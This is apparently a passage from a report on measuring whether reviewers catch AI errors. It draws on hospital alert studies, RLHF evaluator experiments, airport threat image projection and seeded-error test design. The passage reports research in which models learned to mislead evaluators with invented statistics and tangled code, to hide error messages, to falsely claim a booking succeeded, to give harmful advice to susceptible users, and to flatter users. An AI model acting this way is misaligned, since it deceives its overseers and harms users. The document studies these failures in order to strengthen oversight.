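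McCoy and colleagues give no figures for patient harm or for mistakes that an old alert would have prevented. They did advise volunteers to monitor related measures of care quality, but the published evidence of success is mainly that alerts fired less often, which would happen if any frequent alert were turned off. Once an alert is off, the log also can't record which doctors would have heeded it. A fall in firings therefore can't show that the chronic illness alert was useless, though it may well have been.

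### Measuring what happens to patients

In 2018 and 2019, nine intensive care units in the Netherlands tested a system that warned only about drug combinations considered high-risk for their patients. The units switched to it in random order. Among 9,887 patients, the number of such combinations that patients received fell by 12% after adjustment for differences between patients and units.

This is good evidence that a selective set of alerts can make prescribing safer, and these alerts were chosen based on clinical risk rather than overrides. But only five of the nine units had used drug-interaction alerts before, so some of the benefit may have come from introducing them in the other four.

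Few studies of alerts measure patient outcomes. Bell, Khimji and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, reviewed 69 studies, of which 58 found an improvement in prescribing. Only 11 reported on patient outcomes, and seven of those found a benefit. Prescribing improved in 8 of the 13 randomised trials, compared with 50 of the 56 studies with weaker designs, so the overall results are probably too favourable.

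Researchers have no agreed way to tell whether alert fatigue is present. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that defined alert fatigue in a measurable way, using the number of alerts as a proxy. Ten of the 22 reported override rates, but only three reported how many overrides were appropriate.

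Without a better measure, a hospital may treat the wrong problem. If clinicians dismiss all kinds of alerts at a similar rate, fatigue is a likely cause, and fewer, more specific alerts should help. Ray and colleagues argue that if clinicians mostly misjudge one kind of alert, making the danger clearer may work better. Narrowing that alert could cause "dangerous false negatives", where the patient needs a warning and the system gives none.

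Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue as a lasting fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, after accounting for other causes. They acknowledge that nobody has tested this measure yet. It would take more work than counting overrides, because someone would have to keep judging whether responses were appropriate, but it would at least show when clinicians were getting worse at using the alerts.

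### An alert that was hard to refuse

Hospitals can also reduce overrides by making them difficult. In a randomised trial at two medical centres in Philadelphia, some clinicians received a nearly "hard stop" alert when they tried to prescribe the blood thinner warfarin together with a common antibiotic, trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. The combination can cause serious bleeding. Penn Medicine reports that after 57.2% of these alerts, the clinician didn't reorder the drug within ten minutes, compared with 13.5% in the control group.

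This was a great success as measured by overrides. But the university's ethics board stopped the trial after six months because four patients had not received one of the drugs when they needed it. None of them was harmed. In McCoy's framework, these cases were unintended adverse consequences, which an override log counts as acceptances. The researchers found them because they monitored patients' treatment as well as clinicians' clicks.

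The trial forced clinicians rather than persuading them, so it provides little evidence about confident explanations. But it shows that a design can greatly increase agreement with a system while leading people to wrongly follow it in more cases.

### How far the comparison goes

The lessons about measurement apply directly to AI oversight, including that a click may not match what the person finally does. The hospital record also gives little reason to expect better measures to arrive on their own. Researchers have known for many years that some overrides are appropriate, yet reviews still report override rates far more often than whether the overrides were appropriate.

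The overseer of a coding agent, though, does most harm by approving bad code, whereas a doctor usually does most harm by dismissing a correct warning. AI code-review comments are closer to medication alerts, since the main risk is that people dismiss correct ones. When clinicians wrongly ignore most kidney alerts, a more persuasive alert would probably protect patients. Making a review page more persuasive could do harm if people already accept 40% of the agent's errors.

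The tools also change in different ways. A medication alert usually shows much the same text whenever its rule applies, until someone edits the rule or the text. The easiest way to reduce overrides is to turn the alert off, which leaves doctors to rely on their own judgement. Clickbusters did let volunteers rewrite alerts so that clinicians would act on them more often, for example by explaining why the alert had fired. But the volunteers made these changes by hand over two rounds, and the programme didn't repeatedly test competing versions and keep the one clinicians accepted most.

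Hospitals' experience is therefore most relevant to the caveat the team cut from the payment page, "Not tested for payments where the bank's reply goes missing." Like an unpopular alert, the caveat took up people's time, and nobody would have recorded the mistakes it could have prevented. Hospitals offer much less evidence about systems that can write a new, more convincing explanation for every case.

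## What studies of RLHF evaluators show

Language models trained with RLHF write something new for every case, and their developers train them towards human approval. In the main experiment on this, evaluators saw the model's outputs in the same layout before and after training. A better layout therefore can't explain a rise in approval, which makes the experiment a close test of what training for approval selects for.

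### Correctness, approval and the training score

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three quantities, which they call rewards:

- True correctness is whether an output is right according to a thorough check.
- Human judgement is whether a person with limited time thinks the output is right.
- The training score is an automatic imitation of human judgement. RLHF maximises this score because asking a person about every output would cost too much.

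For the payment code, true correctness is whether the code charges each customer once, and human judgement is whether the reviewer approves the change. The training score would be a reward model's prediction of whether the reviewer will approve. A revision loop that counts real rejections optimizes for human judgement directly, without that prediction.

The experiment had two tasks. In question answering, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In programming, it wrote Python programs to solve difficult puzzles. Each puzzle came with an average of 34 tests, and a program was correct only if it passed all of them.

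Wen and colleagues trained one question-answering model on a score learned from people's verdicts on similar arguments, and another on a general score learned from the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' replies. They had too few human verdicts on programs to learn a score the same way, so they watched how people checked programs. The participants wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each program, so the programming score rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This crude rule matched people's verdicts almost as well as people matched each other (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

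Thirty-five evaluators then judged answers, and ten student programmers judged programs. The researchers drew 250 questions for each task and showed evaluators outputs from before and after RLHF without saying which was which. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer, with the passage on the screen, or ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run on their own tests. They earned more money for correct verdicts.

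### More approval, worse judgement

| Task and training score | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved, before and after RLHF | Mistaken verdicts, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific score | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, general score | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

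Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely improved, and it fell by 1.8 points with the general score. The detection rate for programs dropped from about 70% to 52%. With the task-specific score, evaluators did worse than chance.

The figures for the general score also show where the extra approval came from. Let W be the share of all outputs that are wrong but approved, and R the share that are right but rejected. Then

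approval = correctness + W − R

mistaken verdicts = W + R

Approval rose by 9.4 points, correctness fell by 1.8 and mistaken verdicts rose by 7.4, so approvals of wrong answers (W) must have risen by 9.3 points and rejections of right answers (R) must have fallen by 1.9. Disagreement therefore fell by 9.4 points. About four-fifths of this apparent improvement (7.5 points) came from evaluators rejecting fewer wrong answers, and the other 1.9 points came from rejecting fewer right ones.

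Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, made more mistakes after RLHF, so a few gullible people did not cause the increase. Laziness doesn't explain it either, since people judging programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

Training changed the outputs in ways that made people's usual checks fail. Before training, the question-answering model sometimes defended one answer and then drifted into defending the other, which exposed the error. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and it supported them with selected quotations or invented statistics. One evaluator approved a wrong answer because the "statement and statistics" seemed to support it.

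After training, wrong programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. For one puzzle, the original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set of tests, and the trained model's passed only 26.8%. Evaluators still caught the mistake more easily in the original program, because it was in a small, clearly named function. They couldn't follow the trained model's program, so they relied on their own tests, all of which it passed. An agent trained on approvals might similarly learn to write payment code that passes the checks reviewers usually run.

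For comparison, Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness. People's approval of wrong outputs rose far less with these models, which suggests that the flawed score caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

### Faults in the training set-up

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (December 2025), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll questioned whether this was a fair test of ordinary RLHF. They examined the experiment's code and found that the reward model never received the story passage. It scored each argument using only the question, the two answers and the argument itself, so it could reward arguments that sounded right but could not check them against the story.

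The model being trained had a similar problem. The code cut each passage so short that, by a language model's estimate, 86% to 88% of questions could not be answered. If 12% of questions are answerable, a model that gets all of those right and guesses the rest will be right only about 56% of the time. Training could therefore make the model much more convincing but hardly more accurate.

Chandna and colleagues reran the question-answering experiment with the general score. They gave the full passage to both models, switched to a newer language model that could read it, and had that model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. In another run, they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the training score rose. The original result therefore seems to have depended partly on the older model or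 its instructions.

They ran no human study, so they can't say whether evaluators would have judged the new model's answers better or worse. They also didn't rerun the other two settings. In the programming setting, the code had cut off about a third of the puzzle descriptions and limited programs to a fairly short length, which may itself have encouraged dense code.

The original authors replied that they had limited the reward model's information on purpose. They wanted its scores to have the same weakness as a person in a hurry, who can't check every answer against a long article. They added that they had never instructed a model to deceive or explicitly rewarded it for deceiving, and that training software commonly shortens texts.

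This defends the reward model reasonably well, but the shortened passages less well. Hurried judges are realistic, but developers who wanted correct answers would let the model read the full story. The human results still show that evaluators with the passage in front of them approved many more wrong answers from one model than from another that was about equally accurate, but they leave doubt about how often normal training produces such a model.

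### When the evidence isn't on the page

The disputed set-up resembles many review pages. Suppose the coding agent submits two versions of the payment change, one that prevents duplicate charges and one that doesn't. If the page shows only the summary "Adds up to three retries" and the passing tests, it looks the same for both. Reviewers who rely on it can't reject the faulty version more often than the sound one, so the detection rate h equals the mistaken-objection rate f. The formula for the disagreement rate then becomes

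D = e·h + (1 − e)·h = h

When a fault can't be seen on the page, detection falls by as much as disagreement does. Wording can help reviewers tell the two versions apart only if it adds information about them, such as the result of a lost-reply test. Without such information, persuasion is the main way left to gain approval.

The rerun by Chandna and colleagues fits this account. Once both models had the passage, training for approval produced correct answers, because answering correctly had become a good way to score well.

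Reviewers also need time to use the evidence. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), which most people would need about 15 minutes to read. Evaluators had three minutes, so for many questions they probably never reached the decisive sentence, even though it was on their screen. A link to the full code on a review page may help just as little if the reviewer has thirty changes to approve in a morning.

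### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes mathematically what RLHF rewards when evaluators see only part of what a system did, a condition called partial observability. In the paper's model, the evaluator sees something such as a log file, considers what might have produced it, and rates it by the average value of those possibilities.

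The evaluator's estimate may be higher or lower than the true value. The overestimation error is the amount by which it is too high, and the underestimation error is the amount by which it is too low. Averaged over everything the system does,

estimated value − true value = overestimation error − underestimation error

RLHF raises the estimated value. Compare the system that evaluators would rate highest with the one that is actually best. If these differ, the highest-rated system has a higher estimated value and a lower true value, so the left side of the equation is larger for it. Its overestimation error must therefore be larger, its underestimation error smaller, or both. Lang and colleagues name the two possibilities:

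- Deceptive inflation means that evaluators overestimate the system more, and its estimated value is higher.
- Overjustification means that evaluators underestimate the system less, but its true value is lower because making a good impression has a cost.

Their example of deceptive inflation is an AI agent that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose a failed installation is worth −5 if the error is visible and −6 if hidden, since a hidden error is harder to fix. Not trying is worth 0. When the log is empty, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried. An evaluator who thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure will rate the empty log at 0.2 × (−6) = −1.2. That is better than the −5 for a visible error, so the agent learns to hide errors. The evaluator would have to be more than 83% sure of a hidden failure to prevent this.

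In the overjustification example, the agent installs a package that prints nothing when it succeeds. Suppose a successful installation is worth 6 if the agent stays quiet, 5 if it also prints a long log that nobody wants, and 0 if the agent skips the job. An evaluator who sees no output and is 70% sure the installation succeeded, and otherwise assumes the agent skipped it, rates the silence at 4.2. The agent therefore learns to print the log, which is accurate but wastes the evaluator's time.

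Removing the review page's caveat about lost replies resembles deceptive inflation. Filling the page with forty irrelevant test results would be closer to overjustification. Either change could lower the disagreement rate.

Lang and colleagues also tried correcting for the evaluator's limited view. In four toy cases, ordinary RLHF never found the best behaviour, while a method that accounted for what evaluators couldn't see, and what they assumed about it, found it in three. Lang and colleagues attributed one of those successes to luck. The method also needs an exact description of the evaluator's beliefs, which nobody has for real reviewers. Even with that description, approvals sometimes don't contain enough information to identify what the evaluator wants.

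### Feedback from ordinary users

Paid evaluators are at least looking for mistakes, whereas chatbot users often just indicate whether they like an answer, which may have little to do with whether it is right.

For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes on pairs of answers from chatbots that search the web. Users tended to prefer answers with more citations. In a sample of about 800 conversations, the researchers used a language model to check whether the cited pages supported the claims. Irrelevant citations correlated with users' preferences almost as strongly (coefficient of 0.273) as supporting ones (0.285). These correlations don't show that adding an irrelevant citation would win votes.

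Other raters seem less swayed by the mere presence of citations. *SciArena* (2025), which studied a similar platform for questions about scientific literature, found that raters clearly preferred relevant, correctly attributed citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) later analyzed that platform's data and found that people preferred answers with more varied citations but fewer citations overall. Links on a review page may therefore merely reassure reviewers who notice them but don't follow them.

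*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes language models trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one scenario, a chatbot tried to book a flight, but the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about errors and couldn't see what the tool had done, so the chatbot learned to say the booking had succeeded.

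The researchers then used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot began to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Filtering reduced harmful behaviour in some other scenarios.

In a therapy scenario, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful advice. The model learned to identify these users and give them harmful advice, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. An explanation writer that had information about its readers could learn to target particular reviewers in a similar way. If reviewers usually catch 60% of errors, and tailored explanations stop 2% of reviewers from catching any, overall detection falls by only 1.2 percentage points.

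A language model played the users in these experiments, and the researchers designed some of these users to reward bad behaviour. They acknowledge that parts of the set-up are unrealistic. The results show what models can learn in training when such users exist, but they don't measure how many such users there are.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used ChatGPT model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, so that it flattered users and agreed with them when it shouldn't have. OpenAI reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment, so the ratings may not have been the main cause.

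OpenAI's decision to release the update resembles the revision loop even more closely. Its standard evaluations looked good, and users in A/B tests seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the positive results. It later called this "the wrong call". In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

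The update reached all users on 25 April, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. This counts somewhat against the premise that nothing else would reveal the loss, since testers and wider use both revealed a problem. But people can notice flattery in an ordinary conversation, while a reviewer looking at the payment page can't notice a warning that is no longer there.

### From tuned models to tuned pages

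Most of this evidence comes from training, whereas a revision loop usually chooses among finished versions. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a similar result for both methods: each makes a trait more common if it is already overrepresented among the highest-scoring outputs. When a team keeps the better-scoring of two versions, the share of versions with a given trait changes by

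2 × Cov(trait, U)

where the trait is 1 if a version has it and 0 if not, U is the version's score rank from 0 to 1, and Cov is the covariance between them.

Selection can push explanations towards honesty or away from it, depending on what reviewers reward. Suppose half of a team's draft explanations leave out an important caveat. If those drafts have an average approval rank of 0.6 and the others 0.4, the covariance between leaving out the caveat and rank is 0.05, and the share of chosen explanations without the caveat rises to 60%. If reviewers instead reward candour and the ranks are reversed, the share falls to 40%.

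Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available reward models on prompts they wrote, in which a user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the assistant's answer. For roughly 30% to 40% of these prompts, the reward model gave higher average scores to replies that agreed with the user than to replies that corrected the mistake. Choosing the highest-scoring reply from a larger set increased agreement with the user on those prompts and reduced it on the rest.

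Tuning a page is riskier than training a model in one respect. A model can win approval by doing better work, as it did when it had the full passage, but a new page doesn't change the agent's code. Since the code's true value is fixed, the equation from Lang and colleagues means that a page can raise reviewers' average estimate only by making them overestimate the code more, so they catch fewer problems, or underestimate it less, so they make fewer mistaken objections.

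The losses of 18 to 24 points in detection are a poor guide to the size of the effect on a hand-edited page, because RLHF usually selects much more strongly than a design team does and designers don't normally invent statistics. The losses are more relevant to a company that trains its explanation writer on reviewers' approvals.

Reading a few examples may not protect either kind of team. Wen and colleagues point out that developers who spot-check a model's outputs are also human and can be misled in the same way evaluators are. A designer who rereads the payment page after cutting the caveat will probably find it clearer, and has no more reason than the reviewers to think of a lost reply.

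## Testing a tool with known errors

A team can test whether reviewers miss more errors with a new page by giving them some outputs it knows are wrong and counting how many they reject with each version of the page. This takes more work than reading a log of rejections, but it measures the detection rate directly.

### The basic test

Suppose the team collects 400 of the agent's code changes, half sound and half faulty. Some of the faults come from past incidents. Others are seeded errors, which are mistakes deliberately placed among real cases to see whether reviewers catch them. For example, an engineer could take a sound payment change and remove the check that stops a customer paying twice. The tool then has to write its explanation from the altered code, because an explanation of the original would mention the removed check and reveal the fault.

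Each reviewer judges some changes on the old page and others on the new one. The team decides at random which change appears on which page, because the harder changes might otherwise end up on one page. Nobody judges the same change twice, since a reviewer who found a fault the first time would remember it. The reviewers should also be people who do this job. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* covers 22 experiments on AI advice, and 20 of them used lay people or crowd workers.

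The team should report the detection rate and the mistaken-objection rate separately. Researchers often report only one of the two. Of the same 22 experiments, 13 reported how often people accepted wrong advice, but only 8 reported how often they rejected correct advice.

The results should also include review time and confidence. A page could raise detection just by making everyone spend an hour on each change. It could also make reviewers more confident in their wrong answers, as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' new interface seemed to do.

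### Weighing the two kinds of mistake

With two error rates, one version may be better on the first and worse on the second. To choose, the team needs a value for w, the number of mistaken objections that are as bad as one accepted error. The harm per 100 outputs, counted in mistaken objections, is

harm = 100 × [w·e·(1 − h) + (1 − e)·f]

where e is the AI's error rate, h the detection rate and f the mistaken-objection rate, as before.

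Take version B of the review page, which opens with the cases the agent didn't test. Reviewers catch 80% of errors with it and reject 10% of good changes. Suppose a new version C adds the best available argument against each change. Reviewers now catch 90% of errors but reject 25% of good changes. If 15% of changes are wrong, the results are:

| | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|
| Errors accepted per 100 outputs | 3 | 1.5 |
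| Good outputs rejected per 100 outputs | 8.5 | 21.25 |
| Harm if w = 2 | 14.5 | 24.25 |
| Harm if w = 20 | 68.5 | 51.25 |

Version C is better when w is above 8.5. The calculation can also include reviewing time. If version C takes five minutes longer per change and a mistaken objection wastes an hour, the extra 500 minutes per 100 changes equal the time wasted by about 8.3 mistaken objections, and w has to be above 14 for version C to be better.

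The formula must use the error rate from real use, not the one from the test. Half the changes in the test are wrong, and ignoring the extra time, a team that used that rate would prefer version C whenever w was above 1.5. If only 2% of real changes are wrong, w has to be above 73.5, because reviewers then see far more good changes that they could reject by mistake.

Few teams will know w exactly, but they can calculate the value at which the ranking flips and judge whether w is likely to be above or below it. They should settle this before seeing the results, or they may choose the weight that favours the version they like.

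### Measures of appropriate reliance

A detection rate doesn't show whether reviewers caught an error because of the page or would have caught it anyway. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, deal with this by asking people for a decision before they see the AI's advice and again afterwards. They calculate two shares:

- Relative AI reliance covers cases in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. It is the share of these in which the person switched to the right answer.
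- Relative self-reliance covers cases in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. It is the share of these in which the person kept the right answer.

The study's 200 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI was normally right 86% of the time, but the researchers picked each person's 16 reviews so that it was right on half. Highlighting the words behind the AI's verdict raised relative AI reliance from 29.6% to 38.9%. Relative self-reliance did not change significantly (71.9% to 69.5%).

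Schemmer and colleagues conclude that people hadn't simply become more willing to follow the AI. They may be right, but their test statistic is compatible with anything from a 10-point fall in self-reliance to a 5-point rise. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found a trade-off. Explanations with examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations that only pointed out important features, but they lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation.

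On the review page, reviewers would make their first decision about the code before seeing the agent's explanation. Suppose they reject 40 of 100 faulty changes at this stage. If they still reject 24 of those 40 after reading the explanation, their relative self-reliance is 60%. The measure excludes the other 60 changes because reviewers had already agreed with the agent, so nobody can tell whether they relied on it.

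But those 60 matter for oversight. If the explanation leads reviewers to notice faults in 6 of them, the final detection rate is 30%. If a different page mentions the lost bank reply and leads them to notice 36, the rate is 60%. Both pages get the same score for self-reliance, so a team that uses these measures should also count the errors that reviewers noticed only after seeing the page.

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) ask whether people follow the AI too often or in the wrong cases. Suppose a reviewer's judgement and the AI's differ in 100 cases, and the AI is right in 60 of them. Always following the AI gives 60 right answers. Someone who made perfect use of the available information would follow it 60 times and get 84 right. The reviewer actually follows it 70 times and gets 64 right, but could have got 80 right by following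 it in the best 70 cases.

Following the AI too often therefore loses 4 right answers (84 − 80), and following it in the wrong cases loses 16 (80 − 64). Guo and colleagues divide each loss by 24, the number of right answers that perfect use of the information would have gained, which gives a reliance loss of 17% and a discrimination loss of 67%. The method also works with money or any other payoff in place of right answers, so it can give the two kinds of mistake different weights.

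Guo and colleagues applied it to the law school questions in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues. People followed the AI more often than was best, but this lost them very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. Telling people to be more sceptical would probably have achieved little, because they needed help seeing which answers were wrong. Estimating perfect performance from the same data can exaggerate this kind of loss, but Guo and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a more cautious estimate.

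### Threat image projection

Airports have used seeded errors for many years. Real bombs and guns are so rare in passengers' bags that an airport could hardly judge its X-ray screeners by how many they find. Many airports therefore use threat image projection. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, explain how it works:

1. The system adds a prerecorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun, knife or other prohibited item to the scans of 1% to 4% of bags.
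2. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the threat was a projected one.
3. If it was, the screener checks the bag again without it. If not, staff inspect the bag further.

The system records the hit rate, the share of projected threats that a screener finds. Under EU rules, screeners whose hit rate is too low need extra training, and some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores.

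Buser and colleagues analysed nearly 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They found that a screener needed to see about 100 before their score reached a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation between screeners' scores reflected real differences between them. The usual advice is to require at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for someone, and reaching that level took 214 projected threats on average.

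The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Across 1,184 of these tests, screeners whose hit rate was one standard deviation higher had almost 50% higher odds of finding the item. But screeners found 79% of the real items, a smaller share than they found of the projected ones. The hit rate is therefore useful for comparing screeners, but it overestimates how many real threats they would catch.

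The method also became less able to tell good screeners from very good ones, because the average hit rate rose over the four years. By the last six months, reaching a reliability of 0.7 took 189 projected threats. The data can't show whether screeners had become more skilled or had learned to recognise the images.

The airport's records also contained no usable rate of mistaken objections, because screeners reject many bags for other reasons, such as oversized bottles of liquid. That rate matters because a screener who pressed the button for every bag would have a perfect hit rate. And screeners may assume that a bag is safe once they see the system's message that it contains no projected threat.

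Some projected threats also look fake. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger had 51 screeners rate 600 images. After correcting for how they had picked the images, they found that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an unlikely scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for threats projected onto a bag. Screeners could learn to look for the flaws instead of the weapons.

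The flaws seem to have had a small effect so far. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, gave the images to 83 other screeners and found that threats at an odd angle to the rest of the contents were easier to spot. They estimate that without such flaws the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%.

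Seeded code can have similar flaws. An engineer who removes a safety check may leave behind an unused variable that the agent would never have written. The team could ask engineers outside the test to guess which changes had been altered, then redo the ones that are easy to spot. The test should also include real faults from past incidents. These faults have their own bias. An earlier reviewer missed them, so they may be harder to find than most.

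The covert tests suggest that seeded faults can be useful for comparing two pages, even if reviewers catch them more often than natural ones. If reviewers catch 80% of seeded faults and 55% of natural ones, the seeded rate would lead the team to underestimate how many errors get through. It can still rank the pages correctly if the page that does better on seeded faults also does better on natural ones, which the team can check on a smaller set.

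### How many errors the test needs

Suppose the team wants to know whether a new page has lowered detection from 60% to 50%. The number of faulty changes that reviewers must judge with each page is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [h₁(1 − h₁) + h₂(1 − h₂)] / (h₁ − h₂)²

where h₁ and h₂ are the two detection rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the pages are equally good, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of noticing a real fall of this size. The result is 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385 faulty changes per page.

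If 1% of changes contain real errors, reviewers would have to judge about 38,500 ordinary changes with each page to see 385 errors. A team that reviews 200 changes a day would need 385 working days to test both pages, and someone would also have to find out which of the 77,000 changes were wrong. With a test set in which half the changes are faulty, the same team would need 1,540 reviews, or about eight days.

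These figures are based on independent reviews, but verdicts from the same reviewer tend to be similar. If each reviewer judges 20 faulty changes and the correlation between those verdicts is 0.05, the requirement rises by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, to about 750 faulty changes per page. Having each reviewer use both pages offsets some of this increase. The team also needs many different faults, because it would learn little about other errors from 385 reviews of the same double charge.

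Small losses are much harder to notice. In the earlier example of a revision loop, detection fell by about 1.3 percentage points a round. The team would need about 22,000 faulty changes per page to notice the fall after one round. After ten rounds, detection had fallen from 60% to 47%, and about 230 faulty changes per page would be enough. So it makes sense to compare the current page with the original from time to time, not just with the previous version.

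### Reviewers who expect errors

A test full of errors could make a poor page look safe, because people who know that half the cases are wrong will look harder than they do at work. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a well-known experiment on visual search in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

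This low-prevalence effect mostly changes how much evidence people need before they report a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined results from 29 publications and found a large shift in the decision threshold when targets were rare, but no reliable change in sensitivity. The shift was stronger when people learned after every case whether they had been right. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so the true effect may be somewhat weaker than the average.

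If code review works in the same way, the sensitivity the team measures in the test should carry over to normal work better than the detection rate. Suppose reviewers in the test catch 80% of errors and reject 20% of good changes. In normal work, with the same sensitivity but a threshold half a standard deviation higher, they would catch 63% of errors and reject 9% of good changes. The team could make this adjustment for both pages before comparing their costs. But reviewing code is different from searching a picture for a hidden shape, and a confident explanation might affect relaxed reviewers more than alert ones. If a page passes the test, the team should therefore also run a trial of it in which errors are rare.

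One option is to seed a few errors into everyday work, as airports do in baggage screening. If 3% of the team's 200 daily reviews contained a seeded error, the team would collect 770 verdicts on seeded errors in about 128 working days. Reviewers should know that this happens, and the system must stop any seeded error they approve from reaching customers.

Seeding errors also changes the reviewer performance it measures. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for rare letters among similar shapes. Adding cases with known targets, and giving feedback on each, helped the students find more of the other targets without increasing false alarms. When the students had to look for both T and O but the added cases contained only one of them, they got no better at finding the other.

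A team that seeds only payment faults may make reviewers better at finding those faults and wrongly conclude that the reviewers have become more careful in general. The team should seed many kinds of fault, including some it has never used before. The benefit may also disappear if the company stops seeding. Seeding does not necessarily replace a second reviewer either. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases into simulated breast screening did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

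### When experts don't know the answer

A known-error test requires outputs that someone knows to be right or wrong, but in some work even experts disagree. The easiest solution is to test the page on tasks whose answers a computer can check, as Wen and colleagues did with programming puzzles. The results apply best to similar work. A page that helps people find a failing calculation may not help them judge whether a design will be easy to maintain.

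A second source of answers is a slower review by better-informed people. The team might give three engineers a day to review each change, with the full code and a copy of the payment system to experiment on. The engineers should not see the explanation that the page will show. If a misleading explanation persuaded them too, they would label a faulty change as sound, and the page would score well for misleading reviewers.

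The engineers will still make some mistakes, but the test still works if they make only a few. Suppose 10% of the changes they label as faulty are actually sound. Reviewers who catch 60% of real errors and reject 10% of good changes will then appear to catch 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 10 = 55%. Reviewers who catch 80% and reject the same share of good changes will appear to catch 73%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 18, but the ranking stays the same. If the engineers can't agree on a change, the team can report it separately. Dropping these changes would leave only the easier cases.

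Sometimes a team learns that an approved change was faulty only months later, when it causes refunds or an emergency fix. The team can then check which page the reviewer used. Such outcomes reflect real harm, but they are slow to appear, and they don't show which rejected changes were fine, because the company never releases those. The team will also count a faulty change as sound if it causes no visible trouble. Later outcomes are therefore best for checking whether the faults in the test resemble those that do damage.

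### A control for persuasion

Even with good answers, comparing two whole pages can't show why one did better. A new explanation may contain a useful test result and also sound more confident. To isolate the effect of presentation, the team can show some reviewers outputs it knows are wrong in the tool's new explanation style, without adding any evidence. Other reviewers see the same outputs and facts in the old style. If reviewers approve more of the wrong outputs in the new style, the wording or layout has persuaded them.

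The team should do the same with sound outputs. In the earlier example, version A raised approval of sound changes from 90% to 95% and of faulty ones from 40% to 60%. The team should reject a style that produces a result like this on its own, even if it is pleasant to read. Comparing the effect on the two kinds of output requires about twice as many reviews in each group as a simple comparison of detection rates.

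A stricter version uses an empty explanation, which has the usual length and tone but no information about the change. Lai and Tan included something similar in a study of fake hotel reviews that Guo and colleagues reanalysed. Some participants saw the AI's verdict with random highlighting, and they accepted it more often than people who saw the verdict alone. They were also more accurate, but only because the AI was much better than they were at spotting fakes. If the verdicts had been known to be wrong, the same increase in acceptance would have been evidence against the highlighting.

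## Keeping the test apart from the tuning

A known-error test gives a fair estimate of the detection rate the first time a team uses it. If the team keeps revising the page and choosing versions by their test scores, the scores become less and less reliable because the team is now tuning to them. The disagreement rate became unreliable for much the same reason.

### How a test wears out

Suppose the test contains 200 faulty code changes, and the team tries 20 versions of the review page, with any of which reviewers would catch 60% of errors in the long run. Luck alone makes the measured rate vary with a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, so the best of the 20 will score about 66.5% on average, then fall back to 60% on new cases. A pass mark has the same weakness. If a useless version has a 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 useless versions will pass.

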